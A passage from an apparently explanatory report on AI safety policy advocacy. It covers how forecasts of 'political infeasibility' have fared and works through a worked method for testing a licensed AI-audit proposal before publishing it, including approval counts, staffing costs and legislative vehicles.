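Green-Lowe wanted a base of voters as well as a lobbying office. In February 2025 the Center brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour with them. Green-Lowe planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, including teachers, firefighters and social workers, but the Center closed before then. He thought that one student group looks naive but 20 acting together are hard to dismiss. He also warned that a national movement needs many thousands of people and takes time to build, because most volunteers need months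 before they care enough to recruit others.

ControlAI is trying to create demand among legislators and the public at the same time. It sees lack of awareness as the bottleneck, while other advocates blame a lack of political will. Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that its staff briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, existing supporters began making introductions and the campaign spread faster. She acknowledges that sexualized deepfakes and the speed of AI progress were also raising interest during this period, so the briefings don't explain all of the growth in support.

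The public side of the campaign is smaller than it sounds. ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. If all of them had gone to MPs, each of the 650 members would have received about 15, which might be fewer than they get about a local bus route.

The student who wrote the careers essay doubts that public opinion matters much, and wouldn't expect legislation soon even if 60 percent of voters started talking about AI safety. The November 2026 results partly support this view, since voters were plainly worried about AI, yet a month later the FRONTIER Act still hadn't reached the House floor. But voters also rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot, where the outcome didn't depend on Congress. So far, public hostility to AI has done more to block projects than to pass federal legislation.

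Ball told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to an impulse that begins with the people. If he is right, regulation should come from a popular movement, whether or not he would like the regulation. But the movement's members might want something quite different from what the AI safety researchers who helped start it want. Data centers, jobs and children's use of chatbots worry far more people than the theft of model weights does, and a movement large enough to frighten Congress would probably choose its own demands.

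## When has "politically infeasible" been wrong?

Calling a proposal politically infeasible is a forecast, usually made without a probability or a date. Someone who predicted in 2023 that the United States would never license AI models would have been right that Congress wouldn't do it, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for two of Anthropic's models without asking Congress.

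### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why a proposal's chances change. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, mostly with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists spend years developing and criticizing proposals, mostly out of public view. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. A measure usually passes when all three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window may close within months, so somebody has to be ready to connect the proposal to the problem before it does.

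Airline deregulation, which falls within the period he studied, is an example. Economists had argued since the 1960s that a federal board kept fares high by setting prices and deciding which airline could fly each route. They could point to much cheaper flights within California and Texas, which the board didn't control. Most airlines and their unions opposed any change. Then inflation made high prices a national problem, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that embarrassed the board, and Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. In Wilson's terms this was entrepreneurial politics, and most AI safety rules fall into the same category.

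A researcher has much influence over only one of these processes. The economists could collect fare data and work out what would replace the board, but they couldn't cause inflation or get Kennedy interested. Some windows are predictable, because Congress writes a defence bill every year and a new Congress begins every two years.

Kingdon also found that specialists drop ideas they expect politicians to reject. A mistaken judgment of infeasibility can therefore be self-fulfilling, because nobody has the proposal ready when a policy window opens. His theory doesn't predict when windows will open, though, and it is much easier to find one for any law that passed than to identify one in advance.

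### Forecasts made before the event

Airline deregulation is famous partly because it surprised people. Few people write about proposals that experts called hopeless and that failed, so a list of cases like it can't show how often experts are wrong. Congress enacts about 2 percent of the bills its members introduce. A commentator who called every bill infeasible would be right about 98 percent of the time, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which bill to work on.

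A fairer record includes only predictions published before the outcome, whether or not they proved right. Few such predictions exist for AI policy, and most of those in the table come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 20, 2024 | California's SB 1047 becomes law | 26% | Newsom vetoed it nine days later |
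| June 8, 2025 | California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | Newsom signed SB 53 in September |
| June 8, 2025 | New York has an AI safety bill in 2025 | 24% | The governor signed the RAISE Act in December |
| February 7, 2026 | A federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | 23% | Trump signed an order on model testing in June, which may count |
| May 2026 | The US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 | 23% | No such law by early December |

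The forecasters did well on SB 1047. California governors usually sign the bills that reach them, and participants in *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* put the normal veto rate at about 15 percent. Their explanations for the higher odds included Nancy Pelosi's unusual intervention and Newsom's interest in running for president. By September 20, traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 75 percent. Here, knowledge of the particular politician was a better guide than the general rate. The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047 be enacted before October 1, 2024?* (2024) was 1 percent, from 118 forecasters, but that question closed the day after the veto.

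The next year, California and New York both passed AI safety laws that forecasters had considered less likely than not. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put California's chances slightly below even and New York's at 24 percent. The outcomes don't prove the traders wrong, because an event with a 24 percent chance should happen about one time in four. But a researcher who had treated that number as a no and dropped the New York bill in June would have missed the legislature's vote a few days later.

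The federal forecasts are harder to judge. Manifold's February question covered executive orders as well as statutes, so its result depends on whether an order about models' hacking ability counts as an "AI safety" order. The May figure comes from Polymarket, a real-money market, and Orrery's *The market moved* reports that it had fallen seven points in a day. But the market's trading volume was about $150, and one person with $50 could probably have moved the price, so the figure is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

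Written predictions can be more useful because they include reasons. State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* explains why its researchers predicted in 2025 that the Trump administration would act against state AI laws by executive order. They reasoned that the Senate's 99 to 1 vote had closed a legislative route to preemption without ending the demand for it. The order came within two months. They also predicted that the courts would have the final word, which was still unresolved when they reviewed the prediction.

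In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted in January that Congress would be deadlocked on AI until the midterms and that Alex Bores would probably lose his primary. He was right about both. He also expected little else to happen in AI policy before November, but in June the administration created its testing process and issued the licence letter to Anthropic.

Leicht's reasoning about Congress was sound because he counted votes and asked who gained by waiting, but a president doesn't need those votes. Of these forecasts, the most clearly wrong were about a state legislature and the White House, which can both act while Congress is stuck. Anyone who calls something infeasible should therefore say which body can't do it.

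### How well experts predict politics

The standard study of this question is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions, mostly as probabilities, from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. On average, these experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules that assumed recent trends would continue beat them. About 15 percent of the outcomes they said had no chance of happening did happen, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

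The first of those figures is the closest thing to an error rate for "politically infeasible", but it doesn't apply directly to legislation. Tetlock asked mainly about elections, wars and economies, not whether a given bill would pass. Congressional staff who follow one committee may be better at predicting what that committee will do. Most bills also fail, so a confident prediction that a bill won't pass is much more likely to be right than an equally confident prediction about an election.

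Later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Tetlock's team found that some amateurs, who thought in precise probabilities and revised them often, predicted world events consistently well. But most of the questions covered a year or less, and the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier work had fallen close to chance when they looked about five years ahead. So a policy adviser's view of the next defence bill deserves more trust than their view of what will be possible in 2031.

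### What European experts want and what they expect

Experts may also drop proposals they favour because they don't expect them to succeed. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what experts wanted and what they thought likely. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreement among experts rather than seeking consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. Most were academics, think tank or NGO staff, or EU officials. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one the second.

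In the first round, respondents rated statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for likelihood and one for desirability.

| Statement | Rated it likely | Rated it desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 81% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will severely restrict ever larger models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |

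Respondents were similarly keen on citizens' panels for AI policy and doubtful that the EU would create them. But when asked to rank priorities, they put citizen participation last. People may rate a policy as very desirable without being willing to give up anything for it, so part of the gap between what respondents wanted and what they expected may reflect weak support rather than pessimism.

In the second round, 84 percent of the panel called money and staff for enforcement important to keeping the AI Act up to date. Only 61 percent said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI, which drafters had treated as a main safeguard. The panel thus expected the outcome to depend more on implementation capacity than on the Act's wording.

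With so few respondents, one person moves a first-round result by almost five percentage points. Ojanen and colleagues also admitted newcomers to the second round and didn't ask anyone to revise earlier answers, so the study doesn't show whether discussion would have changed minds. It also doesn't show whether the pessimists were right. Only two of the 22 thought severe restrictions on large models were likely, and two years later the US letter to Anthropic took two leading models offline. That was too brief and narrow to count as the restrictions in the statement, but it came from a government the panel probably wasn't thinking about.

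### Is political will the bottleneck?

If experts already know which policies they want, designing more policies may not help. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that an extra hour now does more good in advocacy than in research. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason.

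Segerie's case starts from existing measures that few companies or governments apply. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic the highest score, 35 percent. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 59 percent just by combining the practices its competitors already used. Governments could also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned this measure, but the United States still hadn't mandated it when he wrote.

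He blames low awareness. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. He would like the American field to move from about 3.6 researchers per advocate to equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. The 3.6 figure comes from Green-Lowe, so the two men's agreement isn't independent evidence.

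Some of Segerie's numbers are weaker than his argument. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for particular words and found "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check every submission for the idea instead of the word, and it found concerns such as loss of control in 108, or 7 percent. Segerie replied that only about nine described a threat to humanity's existence. He also writes that the number of members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control has grown from a handful in early 2023 to 40, and that it doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, the count would have passed 150 by mid-2026 even if it had started at one. Growth from a handful to 40 is closer to one doubling a year.

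The main reply is that political demand for action produces bad law when there is no workable legislative text. Segerie discusses a version of this argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who warns that when advocates raise alarm without concrete proposals, people can respond in harmful ways, such as racing to build the technology first. In January Leicht predicted that Congress would act on AI in 2027 mainly because it felt it had to do something, and that the result might be broad preemption in exchange for rules on minor harms. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he said that politicians who want to act on AI "don't really know just yet" what to do. The AI Kill Switch Act supports this worry, since its text might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

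Segerie answers that advocates have plenty of concrete requests now, including enforcement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He agrees in part with a commenter who suggested that policy changes in a crisis and draws on whatever plans are already available, but adds that officials pick up plans that have champions in place and come from people they trust. He also rejects waiting for a disaster to persuade everyone. After Anthropic announced Mythos, officials he met became more interested in hacking but not in loss of control, and some asked whether it was all hype. He admits that CeSIA was too slow to use the moment. Kingdon's theory predicts much of this, because a window opens for the problem that officials recognize and helps advocates of related problems less.

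Segerie's conclusion holds for some proposals but not others. DNA screening has had a workable design for years, so another paper on it would probably add little. The Chip Security Act had unanimous support in committee by March 2026, but its drafters still hadn't settled what a company must do when a chip stops replying. That is a technical question that more meetings with legislators wouldn't answer. Segerie also allows for technical work, and his list of useful research includes setting risk thresholds that regulators can enforce and building shared safety tools that small developers could adopt cheaply.

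### Writing for the current mood

A researcher who wants a policy passed soon can describe it in whatever terms officials currently like, but those terms change quickly. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends looking for safety proposals that also "genuinely" serve another goal. For example, a government that can test AI models also learns what foreign models can do. She warns against presenting a safety measure under false pretences, and advises preparing blueprints for rules that can't pass today in case interest returns.

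The case against going further than this is that borrowed arguments later work against the advocates who used them. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes a hypothetical in which advocates win a rule by talking only about bioweapons, when their real concern is AI that escapes human control. Companies then learn to keep biological information out of their models, and legislators consider the matter closed. To get a stronger rule, the advocates must reopen the law and explain why they never mentioned their main worry. The post now carries a note that it no longer fully represents its author's views. One commenter replied that small near-term rules buy time and build contacts, and that legislators expect advocates to choose their emphasis.

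Leicht similarly complains in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that "transparent political opportunism" can hurt AI policy with both parties. Few documented cases show this harm directly. In the clearest one, advocates lost credibility over their early warnings about biological weapons. That case involved overstatement rather than disguise, but in both, the advocate's argument failed when new evidence appeared.

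It is also unclear whether popular issues lead people to the less popular one. A policy advocate commenting on Segerie's post described a randomized trial by Social Change Lab, in which about 3,500 people read about one of several harms from AI. Job loss was the harm people raised first unprompted, but reading about it was among the least effective ways to get them to act. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The trial tested members of the public, and officials may respond differently. Still, it suggests choosing a subject that explains the real danger, even if another subject polls higher.

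### Should advocates ask for a pause?

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, which would slow the training of new models. Leicht (2026) argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose such a pause.

He thinks the present situation is better than a restart would be, because several private companies lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of computing power limits sudden jumps in ability. He also doubts the coalition for a pause, which appeals to the populist left and the populist right, because he can think of little that Sanders and Josh Hawley have agreed on that became law. Moderate senators can easily show they aren't against technology by condemning a pause.

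Leicht's most important argument is that partial success for the campaign to pause AI would be worse than failure. A pause in one country would send money, chips and researchers elsewhere, so advocates want an international treaty. But a treaty would take years, and politicians facing an election would pass the domestic pause and promise the treaty later. A weakened version of a radical climate policy still cuts some emissions, but Leicht thinks a weakened pause would move AI development beyond the reach of democratic governments.

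*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that Leicht assumes a fixed political climate, although research by the polling firm Blue Rose found AI growing in importance to voters faster than any other issue. It argues that concern about extinction strong enough to pass a pause should also be strong enough to shape the details. It predicts that the president would veto a pause limited to one country or use it to negotiate with other countries. The paper also objects that Leicht, whose alternative begins with transparency and outside audits, doesn't say what happens if an audit finds a model too dangerous to release.

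Leicht conceded in a response that he hadn't fully explained why a pause would mean starting again under worse conditions. But he maintained that advocates of a pause could be strong enough to help popularize one yet too weak to make the coalition supporting it wait for a treaty.

Events since March support both Leicht and the reply, on different points. November's local votes against data centres fit the reply's claim that the political climate was changing. In Leicht's favour, Congress has not passed a moratorium, and senators he described as moderates, such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the idea within hours of its introduction. His fear that demanding a moratorium would spoil more modest safety bills looks too strong so far, since Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act four months later with cosponsors from both parties. His worst case, a pause that binds only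 the United States, would need a majority in Congress that does not yet exist.

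## How can a researcher test a proposal before publishing it?

A researcher can find many of a proposal's political and administrative weaknesses in a few days, using public documents and some arithmetic. The six steps below use one example, a proposed rule requiring the largest AI developers to let government-licensed auditors examine them every six months.

The duty comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own published safety plan and whether that plan kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

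### Name the agency and its legal authority

The draft makes CAISI, now called CAISSI, responsible for licensing auditors. No existing law lets the center license anybody, so the audits need a new statute. Under the draft, the center could grant and revoke licenses and read auditors' reports, but it couldn't fine a developer. Only the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The proposal therefore depends on Justice Department lawyers as well as the center's engineers.

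Checking each power in a proposal against its text can reveal faults that a technical reviewer would miss. One clause bars any government from using information that a company gives CAISI "to regulate an activity of such entity". Another tells CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General. A developer could argue that the first clause prevents its audit reports from being used in court. The drafters probably meant to protect companies that share information voluntarily, and a one-line exception for audit reports would fix this.

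The standard for a licence is also hard to apply. CAISI's director would have to find that an auditor's plan was adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The draft defines "acceptable" as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. There is no agreed way to make this comparison, and an auditor denied a licence could sue over it. A researcher who knows model testing could suggest a narrower standard, such as a list of tests that every auditor must be able to run.

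If a new statute seems unlikely to pass, an existing legal power may achieve part of its aim. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a developer that publicly promised outside audits and never had them done. However, a company could avoid that risk by not promising audits in the first place.

### List who gains, who loses and who can block

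Wilson's two questions are a good start, but the list should name organizations and people. The public would gain if audits prevented a disaster. Auditing organizations would gain more directly, because the law would create demand for their services. Developers would bear the cost, but some support audits. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing.

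A researcher should find out why a company supports a rule that will cost it money. The company's support may depend on preemption, or the company may expect the cost to hurt smaller competitors more. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a September paper that warned of such "regulatory moats" and of industry capture.

Some opponents of a proposal for licensed audits may share its goal. On November 10 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.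 He might accept licensed audits alongside NSA reviews but resist them as a substitute. A paragraph on how the two would fit together could therefore win more votes than another page on audit methods.

### Count the approvals

As a separate bill, the audits would need roughly ten approvals, beginning in Congress and ending at CAISI.

1. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approves the bill.
2. The House Science Committee approves it or gives up its claim.
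3. The House passes it.
4. A Senate committee approves it.
5. The Senate ends debate with 60 votes and passes it.
6. Both chambers agree on one text.
7. The president signs it.
8. Congress gives CAISI money to start work.
9. CAISI writes the licensing rules, and the White House clears them.
10. CAISI licenses at least one auditor that developers can hire.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky explained why long lists like this are dangerous in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works there. Three years later it had spent about $3 million, although hardly anyone opposed the programme. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that it needed. If each of n approvals has the same probability p, and none affects the others, the probability of getting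 them all is:

P = pⁿ

If a proposal needs ten independent approvals and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With seven approvals the chance is already below half, and with 70 it is less than one in a thousand.

In practice, some approvals are harder to get than others. Suppose the audits had a 50 percent chance at each of three points, the Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate's 60 votes and the president's signature, and a 90 percent chance at each of the other seven. The overall chance would be about 6 percent. Raising the chance of one hard approval to 80 percent would bring the overall chance to nearly 10 percent, while raising an easy one from 90 to 99 percent would add less than one percentage point.

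These probabilities are guesses, but the result is close to the historical rate. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found 558 AI-related bills in the records of the six Congresses since 2015, of which 14 (2.5 percent) became law. The rate for ideas is probably higher, because a bill can fail while its text passes as part of a larger one.

#### Why the arithmetic is too gloomy

If the formula were right, almost no complicated programme would ever work. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Elinor Bowen (1982) pointed out that people who lose a decision usually try again, that they can combine several decisions into one package, and that early agreements make later ones easier. Each of these greatly raises the chance of getting all ten approvals.

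| Assumption | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each, none affecting the others | 35% |
| Four of the ten combined into one decision | 48% |
| Each success halves the risk of refusal at the next | 81% |
| A second, independent attempt after any refusal | 90% |

The second row fits the audits well. If leaders put them in the annual defence bill, the two floor votes, the agreement between the chambers and the signature would in effect become a single decision about whether to include the audits.

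The last row is the most optimistic, because a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. The second attempt at chip location verification went better only after new prosecutions and a scandal, while the same opponents kept fighting broad preemption of state laws. A second attempt at a defence bill also takes a year.

Winning one approval can also make another less likely. In the example, the limit on state laws attracted some developers but drove away unions and state officials. With ten approvals at 90 percent each, the overall chance could be as high as 90 percent if they all depended on one question, such as the president's opinion. It could be zero if every concession that won one approver lost another. The formula is therefore unreliable for forecasting but useful for comparing two designs of the same proposal. All else equal, a design that needs one fewer approval is usually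 better.

### Estimate staff and money

In *Backward Mapping* (1979), the education policy scholar Richard Elmore proposed a way to find out what a rule requires of the people who carry it out. A planner starts with the behaviour the policy is supposed to change, then asks what each level of administration above could do about it and what it would need. Elmore criticized planners who instead start with what legislators intend and work down.

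For the audits, that behaviour is a manager's decision to release a model with a known, serious flaw. The auditor is one level up and needs enough access to find the flaw, which the draft would provide by requiring developers to give auditors access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. A CAISI reviewer is above the auditor and has to notice that the developer hasn't fixed the problem. A Justice Department lawyer is above the reviewer and needs a violation to take to court.

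Read this way, the draft has a gap. A developer could be penalized for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, missing a report, lying in one or breaking its own safety plan, but not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. A developer with a weak plan could therefore follow it and reject the advice without penalty. Bogen makes a similar point when she says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. Public embarrassment wouldn't fill the gap, because CAISI would publish only combined summaries of many audits. The sponsors could amend the draft to require fixes or the publication of each auditor's opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

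#### How many reviewers?

The number of audits depends on the number of developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four that would face audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold, and a few other large companies may have trained a big enough model. The middle case below therefore assumes eight developers.

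The other assumptions are guesses about work nobody has done yet. A reviewer spends 40 weeks a year on audits, after leave and training. "Other staff" means the people who write rules, license auditors, read incident reports and manage the office. Each person costs $390,000 a year, the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a technical expert at BIS.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
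| Developers | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Audits a year | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Weeks of staff time to review each audit | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviewers | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Other staff | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Total staff | 6 | 20 | 45 |
| Yearly cost | $2.3 million | $7.8 million | $17.6 million |

In the middle case, for example, 16 audits at 25 weeks each make 400 weeks of work, which is ten people's time.

The middle case would use more than three-quarters of CAISI's $10 million and leave about five people for all the center's present work. The high case would cost nearly twice the budget. Even the high case is far below the $100 million a year in the draft, so a sponsor who had to accept less could still pay for the audits. If CAISI could hire at the $240,000 average that CBO used for the Chip Security Act, the middle case would cost $4.8 million. None of these figures includes computing time, which CAISI would need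 if it repeated any of the auditors' tests.

The least certain number is the estimated time to review one audit. Doubling that time in the middle case would raise the cost to $11.7 million. Researchers could measure it by writing a mock audit report on a public model and timing an experienced evaluator's review.

#### What the yearly total hides

The first audits would be due one year after the law took effect, and then every six months. If every developer had the same deadline, eight reports would arrive together. Ten reviewers would need 20 working weeks to read them, so they would finish the last report just before the next batch arrived. By then, the developer might have replaced the model that report covered. Staggering the deadlines would spread the work evenly at no extra cost.

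The schedule would also be tight at the start. Commerce would have 60 days to set up CAISI in its new form and another three months to appoint a director. That would leave about seven months to write the licensing rules, collect public comments and approve auditors before developers had to hire one. If CAISI were late, developers would have a duty they couldn't legally fulfil, as nearly happened under the EU's AI Act. The audit section would expire three years after the law passed, so each developer would complete only four or five audits even if CAISI were on time.

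Auditors may be harder to find than funding. If each audit took ten specialists three months, 16 audits a year would need about 52 full-time people. They would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which employs most people with the right skills.

The draft would partly solve the budget problem by letting CAISI charge auditors and large developers enough to recover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. In the middle case, the fees would come to about $1 million a year for each of eight developers, or 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue. This would largely remove the eighth approval on the list. But CAISI would depend financially on the companies it oversees, as the US drug regulator partly does, and it would need ordinary funding until its fee rule was ready.

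### Find a legislative vehicle

In late November, Jay Obernolte still hoped that House Republicans could pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). A researcher who publishes in December should plan for the next Congress, where the audit proposal could advance in at least three ways.

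- **A new version of the FRONTIER Act.** The whole design fits, but the bill needs every approval on the list, and leaders may combine it with measures that attract other opponents.
- **The defence bill.** This saves approvals, but the armed services committees would want a military reason. Audits of the models that the Defense Department buys would fit better than audits of every large developer.
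- **The Commerce spending bill.** Appropriators could set aside money for CAISI to run a trial audit with a willing company. The arrangement would last a year, and congressional rules discourage new legal duties in spending bills.

The choice of agency affects which committees review a bill. The House referred Gottheimer's bill to the Intelligence Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, probably because of the NSA's role. Giving the NSA a part in the audits might answer his objection, but it could also send the bill to another committee.

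A proposal meant for a defence bill also has to fit the bill's calendar. The armed services committees usually write their versions between spring and summer, so a sponsor needs finished text by early spring. A paper published in July will probably have to wait for the following year's bill.

### Write the weaker version

Before a negotiator asks for concessions, the researcher should decide which parts of the proposal to give up. The staff figures below use the middle assumptions, and the third row assumes that CAISI would cut half its other staff if it had no auditors to license.

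| Version | CAISI staff | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed audits every six months | 20 | Nothing |
| Licensed audits every year | 15 | Faster warning when a model changes |
| Yearly audits without licences, with full reports to CAISI | 10 | Government control over who may audit |
| Audits only of models the Defense Department buys | Few or none | Developers that don't sell to it |

The third version needs no licensing rules, so it avoids the ninth and tenth approvals and the hardest legal standard in the draft. It is probably the best fallback if CAISI's budget stays near $10 million. Its main risk is an auditor that favors the company it audits, but CAISI staff would see the full reports and could at least notice a careless auditor.

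Some features of an audit law shouldn't be negotiable. An auditor who sees only what the company selects can't find much, and people outside the company can't act on a report they never see. An audit without either feature might do harm by reassuring people. The companies that signed September's voluntary accord have already agreed to hire outside auditors, so a weak law could add nothing.

A weaker version of a proposal is a fallback only if the researcher would still support it even if Congress passed nothing else on the subject for ten years. It may be wise to keep the fallback out of the published paper, since opponents would treat it as the starting point. The sponsor's staff should have it in writing, though, because they may have only an hour to respond when leaders propose a cut.

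### Can software do any of this?

Several research groups published tools in 2026 that score or simulate AI policies. These tools can help with parts of the procedure, but none has been shown to predict whether a proposal will become an enforced rule.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score how strongly a document emphasizes five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. They built the scores from experts' advice and from word patterns in small sets of 10 to 28 documents per goal. They then compared commercial language models with a model trained on their own scoring rules, and they warn that commercial models give different answers depending on the prompt. The tool might show that a bill intended as a safety measure reads more like industrial policy, which could affect how offices receive it.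 By design, the scores don't measure whether a policy would work.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the official policies of seven countries and the European Union in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They tie each score to a particular provision, which is a good habit for any researcher, and assess whether institutions are ready to carry out their commitments. But they judge readiness from documents and say that the scores don't estimate enforcement or results. For example, a law authorizing $100 million for CAISI could make the center look ready even if it still had only $10 million.

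GPS-Bench, by Le and colleagues, comes closest to a political forecast. A language model receives a measure and the public record that preceded it, then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. Le and colleagues collected 1,233 laws, bills and other measures and had people label 679 cases.

Le and colleagues score predictions of whether a measure will pass by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on measures that passed and on those that failed, so always guessing "fail" scores 0.50. With the text alone, the model scored 0.80. A simple rule that used only a measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86, because the collection contains mostly successes from some places and mostly failures from others. When also given earlier events, the model scored 0.89, slightly better than the simple rule. A version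 with simulated negotiations reached 0.96, but Le and colleagues call that result contaminated and use it only as an upper limit.

The tool is also unreliable for compiling the list of winners and losers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.39 at identifying the affected actors without extra training and 0.62 with it. It did better at judging whether a measure would help or harm an actor, scoring 0.77 without extra training. A researcher could reasonably ask such a model for groups missing from the list, then check each suggestion.

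The simulated negotiations need even more care. In one, Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership to supply computing power to a federal research programme. In reality, both companies did contribute, but each made its own commitment to the government, as did four other firms. In another set of simulations, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When Le and colleagues told the simulated actors to work together across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. A result that changes so much with the instructions is weak evidence about what governments would do.

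The most serious gap is in testing whether the model can predict failure. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough that the model couldn't have learned their outcomes in training: one vetoed state bill and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. They have therefore recorded predictions for 68 pending measures, which they will score after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
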